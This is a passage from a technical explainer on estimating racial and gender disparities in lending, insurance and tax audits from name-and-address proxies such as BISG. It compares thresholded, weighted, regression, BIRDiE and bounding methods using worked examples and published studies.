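Greengard and Gelman correct the estimates by raking, which adjusts them until they match totals known from another source. Suppose the BISG estimates add up to 80,000 Hispanic voters in a state, but a survey puts the total at 100,000. Raking multiplies every Hispanic estimate by 1.25, then rescales the estimates for each surname in each county to add up to the actual number of voters with that surname there, and repeats both steps until all the totals agree. In Florida, this reduced the mean absolute error from 10% to 4%. The method works for voters because the government surveys them and states publish their names and addresses. To use it for a lender's applicants, an auditor would first need a reliable total for each race.

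Another option is to use only the surname. Fisher and colleagues test this version, which needs no assumption about location but has less information for telling groups apart.

### How often a label is right

An auditor who wants a single group for each person can pick the most probable one. Xin and colleagues did this with BIFSG for 1.85 million North Carolina voters, using ZIP-code areas, and compared the labels with the voters' self-reported race. The table is calculated from their counts.

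| Group | Voters who reported it | Voters labelled with it | Share of the labels that are right | Share of the group's voters who got the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 1,307,952 | 86% | 91% |
| Black | 433,825 | 379,681 | 74% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 100,668 | 74% | 79% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 26,848 | 67% | 57% |
| Other | 54,639 | 36,709 | 20% | 13% |

Overall, 81% of the labels in the table are right. BIFSG labelled 379,681 people Black, and 280,480 of them (74%) were. That is only 65% of the 433,825 Black voters. BIFSG labelled another 140,072 Black voters (32%) White.

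Both percentages have the same numerator, but their denominators differ because about 153,000 Black voters got some other label, while 99,000 people who were not Black were labeled Black. For every White voter labeled Black, 1.7 Black voters were labeled White, though Xin and colleagues describe the exchange between the two groups as comparatively balanced.

The imbalance arises because White voters are two-thirds of the total. Many Black voters have names that are also common among White people and live in areas with many White residents, so the most likely guess for them is White. Black voters in mostly White areas are especially likely to be missed, which matters if their loan terms or insurance premiums differ from those of other Black customers.

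Which percentage an auditor needs depends on the purpose. If compensation is sent to everyone labelled Black, the 74% implies that about a quarter of the cheques would go to the wrong people. The 65% is the share of people entitled to compensation who would be on the list. A vendor that quotes a single "accuracy" figure does not give the auditor both rates.

### Accurate labels and calibrated probabilities

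Calibrated probabilities can give the correct size of a racial group even when many labels based on them are wrong. Probabilities are calibrated if, among people given a 40% probability of being Black, 40% are Black. Suppose 100 people each have a 40% probability of being Black and a 60% probability of being White. Giving each person the more likely label makes all 100 White, which is correct for 60 of them but misses the 40 who are Black. Adding up the probabilities gives the correct count of 40 Black people, though it doesn't identify which people they are.

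Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, measured the error in race estimates from a commercial file of US voters. In North Carolina, labelling each voter with their most probable race gave a Black share of the electorate 28.2% smaller than the share voters had reported. Probabilities that were too low accounted for 16.3 percentage points of that shortfall, and converting them to labels accounted for the other 11.9. Better calibration would remove only the first part. Compared with summing the probabilities, labelling undercounted voters of colour in 48 of the 50 states. It overcounted Black voters in Washington, DC, where they are the largest group, so the bias favours whichever group is most common locally.

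If a task requires labels, Dong and colleagues show that an auditor can assign them jointly, so that each group's total matches the sum of its probabilities. In their data, this barely reduced individual accuracy. It would reduce accuracy for the 100 identical people above, because the choice of which 40 to label Black would be arbitrary and only about 52 labels would be right on average. Keeping only high-probability labels, another common practice, made the undercount worse.

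Using the probabilities directly also produces errors, though smaller ones. Chasalow and colleagues estimated the racial mix of Florida's voters with standard BISG. Assigning each voter a racial label overstated the White share by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities understated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

Estimates that are well calibrated over a whole population can also be wrong for parts of it. Dasanaike and Imai found that BISG overestimates the White share of voters with unlisted surnames in wealthy tracts. Errors that vary with income are a particular concern in lending, where income also affects the decision.

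### Inferring gender from first names

An auditor can estimate gender from a single table showing what share of people with each first name are women. An address adds almost nothing, because men and women live in the same neighbourhoods. The 2020 census tables provide these shares for the first time since 1990. For most first names, at least 95% of bearers are the same sex, though a few names, such as Harley, Emerson and Quinn, are split almost evenly.

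The table describes all Americans, however, and naming fashions change. The most popular names for babies born in 2020 overlap little with the most common names in the population, so the table may work poorly for a service for teenagers. The same spelling can also represent different names in different cultures. Dong and Wang give the example of "Juan", which is a man's name in Spanish but also the romanised spelling of a character common in Chinese women's names.

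Dong and Wang also object on ethical grounds. They argue that all gender prediction is illegitimate to some degree because it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. In their view, it misgenders some people, reinforces the idea that a name or face reveals gender, and usually offers only two categories. Their argument applies to audits as well as to advertising or surveillance, but they hold that an illegitimate method can still yield a valid estimate of a disparity.

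The argument depends on which aspect of gender causes the discrimination. When a résumé screener sees only names and work histories, that aspect is the gender the name suggests. Dong and Wang therefore recommend that auditors define the quantity narrowly, as "perceived gender based on a resume", and check it by asking recruiters which gender the names suggest to them. They also recommend averaging probabilities instead of labelling each person, which avoids the errors that labels introduce.

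In a 2024 analysis, Gautam and colleagues consider it unacceptable to infer the gender of real people from their names, and only marginally acceptable for invented people. Dong and Wang agree that nothing makes the practice legitimate, but they think unmeasured discrimination may do more harm than the inference. They would allow it only when there is no reasonable alternative, such as linking records to self-reported data, and when the result could lead to some remedy.

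Even then, the method can detect only discrimination against people whom others perceive as women or as men. It cannot show whether a system treats transgender or nonbinary people worse, because a table of names by sex has no category for them. To measure that, the auditor needs data that people chose to report about themselves, or a test designed to detect it.

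## Estimating group differences from imputed race

After calculating BISG probabilities for a lender's applicants, an auditor has to combine them with the lender's decisions to estimate each group's approval rate. Two common ways of doing this can give very different estimates for the same lender.

### The thresholded and weighted estimates

For a thresholded estimate, the auditor picks a cut-off of at least 0.5 and labels each person with the group whose probability is above it. Anyone without such a group drops out of the analysis. The auditor then treats the labels as if they were records:

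rate for group u = favourable decisions among people labelled u / number of people labelled u

A common variant is to label everyone with their most probable group. With two groups, this is the same as using a cut-off of 0.5.

For a weighted estimate, the auditor labels no one and counts each person fractionally in every group:

rate for group u = Σ P(Aᵢ = u | Zᵢ) × Yᵢ / Σ P(Aᵢ = u | Zᵢ)

Here Aᵢ is person i's unrecorded group, Zᵢ is the proxy (for BISG, the surname and address), and Yᵢ is 1 for a favourable decision and 0 otherwise. Suppose an applicant has a 77% probability of being Black and 23% of being White, and gets the loan. The applicant adds 0.77 to the counts of Black approvals and Black applicants, and 0.23 to the same counts for White applicants. Under either method, the disparity is the difference between the two groups' rates.

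Auditors also use imputed race as a variable in a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. Each group's coefficient is its average difference in outcome from a reference group (usually White people) when the other factors are held constant. If the auditor enters only race labels, the coefficients are the differences between the labelled groups' average outcomes, so they contain the same errors as an estimate made directly from labels. Entering the probabilities instead gives a different result from the weighted estimate and requires a separate assumption.

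Fisher and colleagues point out that the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) does not explain how the bureau's analysts calculated disparities from BISG probabilities.

### Four lenders in two neighbourhoods

Chen and colleagues use two lenders from the first section, the income-only lender and the one with a 10-point bonus for group B, to show how the estimates can go wrong. All the high-income applicants (70 from A and 30 from B) now live in one neighbourhood, and all the low-income applicants (30 from A and 70 from B) live in another. The auditor knows only where people live, so everyone has a 70% probability of belonging to A in the first neighbourhood and a 30% probability in the second.

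The first lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the other, so the true gap is 40 points. With a cut-off of 0.5, the auditor labels the whole high-income neighbourhood A and the whole low-income neighbourhood B. The estimated approval rates are then 100% for A and 0% for B, a gap of 100 points, because the auditor has counted all 30 approved members of B as A and all 30 rejected members of A as B. The weighted estimate correctly assigns 70 of the 100 approvals to A and 30 to B.

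The second lender favours group B by 10 points within each neighbourhood but approves 55% of A and 45% of B overall, a true gap of 10 points. The neighbourhoods' approval rates are 73% and 27%, so the thresholded estimate of the gap is 46 points. The weighted estimate puts A's rate at 0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 27 = 59.2% and B's at 40.8%, a gap of 18.4 points. This is also too large, because the weighted estimate assigns each neighbourhood's average to both groups and so leaves out B's advantage within each neighbourhood.

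The table adds two lenders, one that favours A within each neighbourhood and one that approves 60% of A and 40% of B wherever they live.

| Lender | High-income area, approval (A, B) | Low-income area, approval (A, B) | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood alone | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favours B within each area | 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
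| Favours A within each area | 80%, 70% | 30%, 20% | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |
| Group alone | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% | 20 | 8 | 3.2 |

These errors can reverse the result of the four-fifths rule. The second lender's true impact ratio is 45/55, or 0.82, which passes. The thresholded estimate is 0.37 and the weighted estimate is 0.69, so the lender would fail on either estimate. The fourth lender discriminates only by group, and its true ratio is 0.67, which fails. The thresholded estimate is 0.85 and the weighted estimate is 0.94, so it would pass on either.

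Both estimates depend only on the two neighbourhoods' overall approval rates. A lender that approved 73% of each group in one neighbourhood and 27% of each in the other would have a true gap of 18.4 points, but it would produce the same estimates as the second lender, and the auditor could not tell the two apart from the data.

### The sign of the weighted estimate's error

Chen and colleagues proved that, if the probabilities are correct, the weighted estimate has a single source of error. As the number of applicants grows, the estimated rate for group u differs from the true rate by

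−E[Cov(1(A=u), Y | Z)] / P(A=u)

1(A=u) is 1 for members of group u and 0 for everyone else. Cov(… | Z) is its covariance with the decision among people who share a proxy value, such as the same surname and census tract. The covariance is positive if members of u get favourable decisions more often than other people with the same proxy value, and negative if they get them less often. E averages the covariance over the population, and P(A=u) is the group's share of that population.

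With two groups, the covariance at any proxy value equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the two groups' approval rates, where p is the probability of belonging to u. For the second lender, this is 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.10) = −0.021 for group A in both neighbourhoods. Dividing by A's share of 0.5 and reversing the sign gives +0.042. The estimated rate for A is therefore 4.2 points too high (59.2% instead of 55%), the estimated rate for B is 4.2 points too low, and the gap is 8.4 points too large.

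The weighted estimate therefore understates the gap if the advantaged group does better than others with the same names and addresses, overstates it if the disadvantaged group does better, and is correct if they fare alike. An auditor cannot observe this difference but may have reason to believe that it goes one way. In an example from McCartan and colleagues, Black applicants are less likely than White applicants to get a loan at every address and surname, so the weighted estimate would be too small.

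The size of the error also depends on how well the proxy predicts race. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a probability of 50%, about 0.05 at 95% and zero at 100%. At the 70/30 split in the table, the weighted estimate captures 16% of a gap that is the same in both neighbourhoods, so a 20-point gap appears as 3.2 points.

In some situations the error should be close to zero. If a manager judges written applications without knowing the applicants' race, race can influence the decisions only through something in the application, such as a name or address. McCartan and colleagues note that weighting works in this case if the auditor's probabilities take account of everything the manager saw. The same is true of an algorithm. But a credit model uses income and payment history, which BISG does not take into account and which differ by race even among people with the same surname and tract.

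### Why a higher cut-off can make the estimate worse

Thresholded estimates have two sources of error, which can offset each other. For the second lender, the auditor's A label excludes the 30 members of A in the low-income neighbourhood. The members it includes have an approval rate of 70%, compared with 55% for the whole group, so this error alone makes the estimate for A 15 points too high. The label also wrongly includes 30 members of B, whose 80% approval rate raises the estimate by another 3 points, to 73%. The same two errors lower the estimate for B from 45% to 27%.

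Raising the cut-off reduces the second error, because fewer people get the wrong label, but increases the first, because the label misses more of the group. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of four neighbourhoods, where group A makes up 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of applicants. It approves 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of them, regardless of group. The true approval rates are 63% for A and 37% for B, a gap of 26 points. With a cut-off of 0.5, the auditor labels everyone, 75% of the labels are right, and the estimated gap is 40 points. With a cut-off of 0.8, the auditor drops the two mixed neighbourhoods and 90% of the remaining labels are right, but the estimate rises to 60 points because only the neighbourhoods with the highest and lowest approval rates are left. The weighted estimate is 26 points, which is correct because this lender approves both groups at the same rate within each neighbourhood.

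A reader who judges an audit by the accuracy of its labels would therefore prefer the worse estimate.

### The test on 17 million mortgage records

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. These records include the applicant's reported race and whether the lender approved the loan, so the true gaps in approval rates are known. The public data omit surnames, so the researchers estimated race using only the racial make-up of each census tract. In one tract in Autauga County, Alabama, every applicant got an 86% probability of being White and a 10% probability of being Black.

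Thresholding overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants because it estimated the White rate accurately but the Black and Hispanic rates too low. The error was larger at higher cut-offs, and the share of applicants left unclassified rose from 6.5% at a cut-off of 0.5 to 63% at 0.9. A high cut-off keeps only the Black and Hispanic applicants who lived in tracts where their own group predominated, and they had lower approval rates than those in mixed tracts.

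Weighting understated the same gaps. Most people lived in tracts where White applicants were approved more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, and by the formula above this makes the weighted estimate too small.

A cut-off of 0.5, the lowest tested, gave the smallest thresholding error, but Chen and colleagues do not recommend it as a general rule. They attribute the result to a "delicate counterbalance" between two errors. The gap between neighbours pulled the estimate down and differences between tracts pushed it up, but the balance could differ in other data. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, thresholding could overstate or understate the gap, while weighting understated it only slightly. This group's incomes are closer to those of White applicants, and it is more likely to live in mixed areas.

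Using tracts alone probably exaggerates the errors, since adding surnames would distinguish between many neighbours. But Xin and colleagues report that two earlier studies of mortgage data, by Baines and Courchane in 2014 and Zhang in 2018, also found that regressions using BISG labels tended to overstate gaps.

### When both estimates are too small

Labelling each person with their most probable race can also understate a group difference. McCartan and colleagues tested the methods on a million North Carolina voters, whose race and party registration are both on record. The share registered as Democrats is 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among White voters. The weighted estimate was 24.1 points and the estimate from labelling was 32.5 points, both far too small.

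These voters resemble the applicants to the fourth lender in the table. Party registration differs sharply between Black and White people who live in the same place, so an estimate that mixes the two groups misses most of the gap. In mortgage lending, approval rates also vary with neighbourhood wealth, and labelling exaggerates that variation.

Chasalow and colleagues give a formula for the part of the error that arises within a single area. It assumes that the probabilities are correct and that, among people of the same race in the area, the outcome is unrelated to the name:

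estimated gap = true gap × (1 − share of people labelled Black who are White − share of people labelled White who are Black)

If 20% of the people labelled Black are White and 30% of those labelled White are Black, a true gap of 10 points appears as 5. Labelling therefore always shrinks the measured gap within one area. It can enlarge the gap only when the auditor pools areas with different outcomes, because people labelled Black and people labelled White are concentrated in different areas.

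Errors in the probabilities add to these problems. Derby, Dowd and Mortenson (2025), in *Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation*, linked US tax records to data on race and found that BIFSG, the version of BISG that also uses first names, overstates the probability that non-White people are White. Estimates using these probabilities understated the differences between White and non-White taxpayers in the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Fisher and colleagues found an error in the same direction in a study of loans to small businesses. The approval gap was 1.4 points in the weighted estimate with BISG and 2.3 points when race was inferred from images.

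Fisher and colleagues simulated loan decisions for between 100 and 50,000 applicants from five racial groups, repeating each simulation 1,000 times. As the samples grew, the thresholded, most-probable-group and weighted estimates all converged on wrong values, so more data does not correct them. The estimates were correct only when every applicant's race probabilities were 0 or 1, that is, when race was known.

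### Imputed race in a regression

Regulators often want to compare people who are alike in other respects, which calls for a regression. Colorado's draft test requires life insurers to regress approvals and premiums on inferred race, along with policy type, policy amount, age, gender and tobacco use. If a disparity is statistically significant and larger than a set limit, the insurer must investigate which of its data sources contribute to it.

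Xin and colleagues (2026) examined how using labels affects such a regression. They used the 1.85 million North Carolina voters from the label comparison in the previous section, all licensed drivers, and assigned each the average monthly car insurance premium quoted for their ZIP code, age and gender. The quotes were for a standard driver with good credit, a clean record and a 2017 Honda Accord. Premiums in these data can therefore differ by race only because of ZIP code, age and gender. The study cannot show how insurers treat actual customers, but its figures based on reported race give a known answer for checking the labels.

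The table gives each group's average premium above the White average, in dollars a month. The last two columns hold age, gender and the local area's income, poverty and unemployment constant.

| Group | Reported race | Mixing alone | Imputed race | Reported race, with controls | Imputed race, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 | 1.74 | 2.27 |
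| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 | 1.34 | 1.39 |

With imputed race, the gap between Black and White drivers rises from $2.66 to $3.42, and the gap between Hispanic and White drivers falls from $3.55 to $3.32. Two opposing effects produce these changes.

The first effect is mixing. A labelled group contains people from several true groups, so its average premium is a mixture of theirs. If n(k→j) is the number of people from group k whom BIFSG labels j, and βₖ is group k's true difference from White drivers, mixing alone gives label j an average difference of

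Σ n(k→j) × βₖ / number of people labelled j

where the sum runs over all the true groups. Of the 379,681 drivers labelled Black, 74% are Black and 22% are White. If every driver paid exactly the average for their true group, the people labelled Black would pay $2.08 more than true White drivers. The people labelled White would pay $0.37 more, because 11% of them are Black and a few others are Hispanic, Asian or from other groups. The gap between the two labels would be $1.71, as in the table.

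Mislabeling shrinks every gap in these data because White drivers have the lowest average premium. White drivers given another label lower that label's average, and other drivers labeled White raise the White average. In other data with more than two groups, a gap could widen if a group's average premium was close to that of White drivers but many people from a group with a very different average received its label.

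The second effect is that the errors depend on where people live. BIFSG uses the ZIP code as evidence, so White drivers in largely Black areas are the most likely to be labelled Black, and Black drivers in largely White areas the most likely to be labelled White. Xin and colleagues measured this by comparing the number of Black labels in each ZIP code with the number of Black drivers. For every 1,000 Black drivers in a ZIP code above the number that the statewide share would predict, the count of Black labels rose by about 1,220. (The paper defines the error as reported minus labelled, but its figures match its own totals only if the subtraction is the other way round.)

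Black drivers in ZIP codes with an unusually large Black population paid more than other Black drivers, and White drivers in unusually White ZIP codes paid less than other White drivers. Because BIFSG uses location to infer race, the people it labels Black are concentrated in areas with higher premiums and those it labels White in areas with lower premiums. This adds $1.71 to the gap that mixing alone would produce, doubling it to $3.42. For Hispanic drivers, it adds $0.80, less than the $1.02 lost to mixing. Hispanic surnames are usually distinctive, so BIFSG probably relies less on location to identify Hispanic drivers.

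Controlling for other factors does not remove the problem. With only age and gender held constant, the Black–White gap is $2.55 with reported race and $3.26 with imputed race. If a regulator set the limit at $3, the insurer would fail only because of the imputation. Adding the area's income, poverty and unemployment lowers both figures, but the imputed gap is still about 30% too large. The imputed Hispanic gap is too small without controls and slightly too large with them.

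Premiums in these data depend only on ZIP code, age and gender, so neighbours of different races pay nearly the same. According to Chen and colleagues' formula, a weighted estimate should therefore be close to the true gap if the probabilities are accurate. Xin and colleagues tested only labels, so their results are not evidence against every use of imputed race.

### Do the Black and White errors balance?

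Xin and colleagues prove that mislabelling reduces the overall spread between groups' averages if each group keeps its total size and, for each pair of groups, equal numbers of people are mislabelled in each direction. The BIFSG labels meet neither condition. BIFSG labelled 12% fewer people Black than reported being Black, and it labelled 140,072 Black drivers White and 82,036 White drivers Black.

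The imbalance has little effect on mixing. If both numbers were 111,054, their average, the formula above would give a gap of $1.62 between Black and White drivers instead of $1.71. The gaps in the "mixing alone" column all shrink with the actual counts, so the conclusion does not depend on the proof's conditions. But an auditor cannot cite the proof as a guarantee for labels like these, and even equal numbers would not show which people BIFSG mislabels. The increase from $1.71 to $3.42 comes from where those people live.

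### What to compute and show

An auditor should start by reporting how many people are missing before any cut-off applies. The CFPB excluded applicants whose surnames were not on the census list, which it expected to remove about 10% of records, and those whose addresses it could not place at least within a ZIP code. Excluded people may differ from the rest in both race and outcomes, so leaving them out can distort the groups' rates even before anyone is labelled.

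The next step is to calculate the thresholded estimate at several cut-offs, such as 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, chosen before seeing the results. For each cut-off, the audit should report each group's estimated rate, the gap between groups, and the share of people dropped. A single estimate at 0.8 can look precise even if it leaves out most applicants. If the estimates change substantially between cut-offs, none of them can be taken as the disparity.

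The weighted estimate should come with a statement of which way its error probably runs and why. A lender's auditor might argue that Black applicants have lower credit scores than White applicants with similar names and addresses, so the weighted gap is probably too small. The reader can then dispute that argument. Showing the approval rate for people in each band of probability is also useful and needs no labels. For the lender with four neighbourhoods, these rates would be 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, and a reader could see why dropping the middle bands raises the estimated gap from 40 points to 60.

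The true gap can be smaller or larger than both kinds of estimate. For the second lender in the earlier table, the true gap is 10 points and the estimates are 18.4 and 46. For North Carolina's voters, the true gap is 54.6 points and the estimates are 24.1 and 32.5.

The audit should also give confidence intervals, but those from standard regression software are too narrow. Derby, Dowd and Mortenson (2024) explain in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for BIFSG Disparity Estimates* that these intervals omit the uncertainty from estimating race. They use bootstrapping instead, which repeats the calculation on many resampled versions of the data and measures how much the result varies. This gives a more realistic interval but does not correct the biases described above, so in a large audit the interval may be narrow and still exclude the true gap.

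## Correcting the estimate or putting bounds on it

The weighted estimate can greatly understate the gap between two groups when a lender treats them differently within the same neighbourhood. Suppose a lender approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B in each of two neighbourhoods, a true gap of 40 points. Each neighbourhood has 100 applicants, and group A makes up 70% of them in one and 30% in the other, so the overall approval rates are 68% and 52%. Weighting applicants by their neighbourhood's group shares gives estimated approval rates of 63.2% for A and 56.8% for B, a gap of only 6.4 points.

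The same two approval rates are enough to recover the true gap, if the auditor assumes that each group has the same approval rate in both places. Call those rates a and b. Then

0.7a + 0.3b = 68

0.3a + 0.7b = 52

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.4(a − b) = 16, so the gap is 40 points, with a = 80 and b = 40. With many neighbourhoods, one pair of values rarely satisfies every equation exactly, so the auditor fits a straight line by regressing the decision (1 or 0) on each person's probability of belonging to A. The line's height at a probability of 0 estimates B's approval rate, its height at 1 estimates A's, and its slope estimates the gap.

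For the lender that approves everyone in the first neighbourhood and nobody in the second, the approval rates are 100% and 0%, so the regression slope is 100/0.4, or 250 points. The fitted line implies approval rates of 175% for A and −75% for B. The weighted estimate gives the true gap of 40 points.

An auditor can see that an impossible figure is wrong, but a wrong estimate can also look reasonable. Suppose the approval rates in the two neighbourhoods are 60% and 40%. A lender that approves 75% of A and 25% of B in both neighbourhoods would produce these rates, and so would a lender that ignores group and approves 60% of everyone in one neighbourhood and 40% in the other. The true gap is 50 points at the first lender and 8 at the second, but regression gives 50 for both and weighting gives 8 for both. Because the data are identical, the auditor needs to know how the lender decides in order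 to choose between the estimates.

### BIRDiE: comparing surnames within one place

The regression went wrong because location affected approval directly. McCartan and colleagues avoid this by comparing people with different surnames who live in the same place. Their method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people who share the same race, place and any other characteristics the auditor includes. Under this assumption, White voters named Smith and White voters named Thomas in the same county should be equally likely to register as Democrats. Surname then serves as an instrumental variable, meaning that it is related to race, and is related to the outcome only through race.

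Each surname in a place gives one equation like those above, and the unknowns are the rates of a few racial groups. For the lender that looks only at neighbourhood, the approval rate is 100% for every surname in one place and 0% for every surname in the other, so each group's estimated rates are also 100% and 0%. Averaging each group's rates, weighted by where its members live, gives 70% for A and 30% for B, which is the correct gap of 40 points.

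In practice, few people share a surname and a neighbourhood, and solving the equations separately in each place can again produce impossible rates. BIRDiE therefore uses a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0% and 100%. It starts from the BISG probabilities and repeats two steps:

1. Update each person's race probabilities with Bayes' rule, using the person's outcome and the current estimate of each group's rate.
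2. Recalculate each group's rate as a weighted average with the updated probabilities.

Suppose 70% of the people with one surname in a town belong to A, compared with 30% of those with another, and their approval rates are 68% and 52%. The weighted estimates of the approval rate are then 63.2% for A and 56.8% for everyone else. Given these estimates, the probability that an approved applicant with the first surname belongs to A is 0.7 × 0.632 / (0.7 × 0.632 + 0.3 × 0.568), or 72%. For a rejected applicant with that surname, it is 67%. Weighting by the new probabilities widens the gap from 6.4 points to 11.8, and further rounds bring it to 40. By then, the probabilities for approved and rejected applicants with the first surname are 82% and 44%.

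McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on the million North Carolina voters described in the previous section. BIRDiE estimated the gap in Democratic registration between Black and White voters at 48.5 percentage points. The true gap was 54.6, and the weighted estimate was 24.1. BIRDiE removed about 80% of weighting's error but was still about 6 points too low. The 48.5 estimate comes from a version that pools information across areas and uses each area's Black and White population shares as predictors. A simpler version that estimates each area separately gave 47.9. Using census blocks instead of counties made little difference.

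The gains were mostly among Black and White voters. For Hispanic, Asian and Native American voters, all the methods had fairly small errors. The test also favoured BIRDiE, because voters choose their own party rather than having it assigned by someone who has read their names.

### When surnames do affect the outcome

BIRDiE can fail when a system's decisions depend on names, which is the case that most concerns an auditor. Suppose two surnames are equally common among a town's applicants. A screening tool selects 60% of applicants with the first surname, whose holders are 70% A, and 50% of those with the second, whose holders are 30% A, whatever the applicant's own group. The tool then selects 57% of A and 53% of B, a gap of 4 points. Weighting correctly estimates 4 points, but BIRDiE estimates 25 because it attributes the whole difference between the surnames to race.

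Surnames can also be related to outcomes within a racial group. Chinese and Vietnamese surnames are both used to predict "Asian", but if families from the two countries differ in income, surname will be related to loan approval even among Asian applicants in the same place. McCartan and colleagues suggest sorting surnames into finer groups and estimating again with those groups included. For North Carolina, they used nine groups, based mainly on 1930 census records. The estimated registration rates changed by an average of 1 percentage point and at most 3.6 points, so differences between these groups mattered little there. The check cannot detect differences within the groups. McCartan and colleagues also warn that parents' choice of first names varies with social class, so adding first names may improve predictions of race but make it less plausible that names are unrelated to outcomes among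 people of the same race in the same place.

Lenders usually also need to compare applicants with similar credit scores. An auditor can treat each combination of score band and decision as a single outcome, or run BIRDiE on the scores first and then use the updated race probabilities to estimate approval rates. Both methods also require surname to be unrelated to credit score among people of the same race in the same place. This is harder to defend than the original assumption, since recent immigrants may have short credit histories and distinctive surnames.

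### Simpler versions for lenders

Fisher and colleagues proposed two simpler estimators for lenders in November 2025. One is the regression from the start of this section, extended to several racial groups. The other is a maximum likelihood estimator, which finds the approval rates between 0% and 100% that make the observed decisions most probable.

Unlike BIRDiE, which compares people within places, these estimators require approval to be unrelated to both surname and address once race is known. Few lenders can meet that condition, because applicants in richer neighbourhoods tend to have higher incomes whatever their race. The researchers simulated five areas and raised or lowered approval rates in one of them. When the change reached about 30 percentage points, the regression was less accurate than labelling or weighting.

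To reduce this problem, they also test the surname-only variant of BISG. This variant allows approval to vary with address, as long as approval is unrelated to surname within each race. Its estimate is less precise because surname alone separates the races less well. If group A makes up 70% of the people with one set of surnames and 30% of those with another, a chance difference of 1 point between the two sets' approval rates adds 2.5 points to the estimated gap. If the shares are 55% and 45%, the same difference adds 10 points. The surname-only variant needs many more applicants to be as precise.

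One test of the estimators used 54,248 mortgage applications from the Los Angeles area in 2023. The impact ratio, the Black approval rate divided by the White rate, was 86.9%. Weighting that started from the racial mix of the whole metropolitan area had a typical error of 10.6 percentage points in this ratio. Regression that started from a racial mix adjusted to the applicants' incomes had an error of 2.2 points. Weighting and labelling both overstated the ratio, so they made lenders look more even-handed than they were.

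The improvement is weaker evidence for regression than it looks, for three reasons:

- The two figures differ in both the estimator and the starting racial mix. The metropolitan area is 45% Hispanic and the applicants were 17% Hispanic, so the change of mix alone would matter.
- Because the public records omit surnames, the researchers drew an invented one for each applicant according to race. These surnames met the regression's assumption by construction.
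- Regression was less accurate when the researchers gave it the applicants' true racial mix than when they used the income-based approximation. Part of its accuracy therefore probably came from errors that happened to cancel out.

All three authors work for Stratyfy, a vendor. The surname-only variant had larger errors in this test, but the design favoured methods that use addresses, because the researchers kept the real addresses and redrew only the surnames.

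### What proxies can establish without assumptions

An auditor who doesn't want to choose between these assumptions can calculate bounds, the lowest and highest disparity consistent with the data. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that the data usually can't narrow this range to a single value. The paper covers the usual setting for BISG, in which one dataset links proxies to decisions, another links proxies to race, and none links all three. Unless the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the decision, more than one disparity fits both datasets, however many records of the same kind the auditor collects.

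The bounds follow from counting. Let r be the approval rate in a neighbourhood and p the share of its applicants who belong to A. The share of applicants who belong to A and get a loan is

at least max(0, r + p − 1) and at most min(r, p)

For the lender that approves 80% of A and 40% of B, the 70/30 neighbourhood has r = 0.68 and p = 0.70, so the lender approved between 38 and 68 members of A there. In the other neighbourhood it approved between 0 and 30. In total it approved between 38 and 98 of the 100 members of A, and B received the rest of the 120 approvals. The gap between A's approval rate and B's could therefore be anything from −44 to +76 points.

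Better proxies narrow the range. If the neighbourhoods were split 95/5 and 5/95, the same lender would have approval rates of 78% and 42%, and the bounds on the gap would be 26 and 46 points. The auditor could then say that A has the higher approval rate without assuming anything about how the lender decides. The range shrinks to a single value if the proxy perfectly predicts the decision. For the lender that approves everyone in one neighbourhood and rejects everyone in the other, both bounds are 40 points.

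Kallus and colleagues calculated bounds for a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using county, income or both as proxies. The bounds contained the true gaps in every case, but they also contained zero. They were wide mainly because the proxies predicted race poorly, and sampling error added little. For income, the researchers also made the mild assumption that the racial make-up of approved and rejected applicants changes only gradually as income rises. This narrowed the bounds enough to suggest that White applicants were approved at a higher rate than Black applicants, or at about the same rate. Surnames would have made the bounds tighter.

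Their other example uses a more informative proxy than any a lender has. It concerns an algorithm that recommends a high or low dose of warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly between patients. The researchers asked how often the algorithm correctly identified patients who needed a high dose. As a proxy for race, they used genetic variants that predict both race and dose well. The bounds established that the algorithm identified patients who needed a high dose less often if they were Asian than if they were Black or White. Adding data on the patients' other medicines narrowed the bounds further.

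### Two estimates that can bracket the truth

An auditor can take a middle course between assumption-free bounds and a single number by assuming only the direction of certain differences. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* to study which taxpayers the US Internal Revenue Service selects for audit. They had about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits of them, but no record of race, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. The weighted estimate of the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers was 0.81 percentage points, and the regression estimate was 1.34 points.

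Their argument that the true gap lies between the two takes a few lines. Let B be 1 for a Black taxpayer and 0 for anyone else, b the estimated probability of being Black, and Y 1 if the IRS audited the return. Algebra reduces the three quantities to

true gap = Cov(Y, B) / Var(B)

weighted estimate = Cov(Y, b) / Var(B)

regression estimate = Cov(Y, b) / Var(b)

If the probabilities are calibrated, the covariances split as follows:

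Cov(Y, B) = Cov(Y, b) + E[Cov(Y, B | b)]

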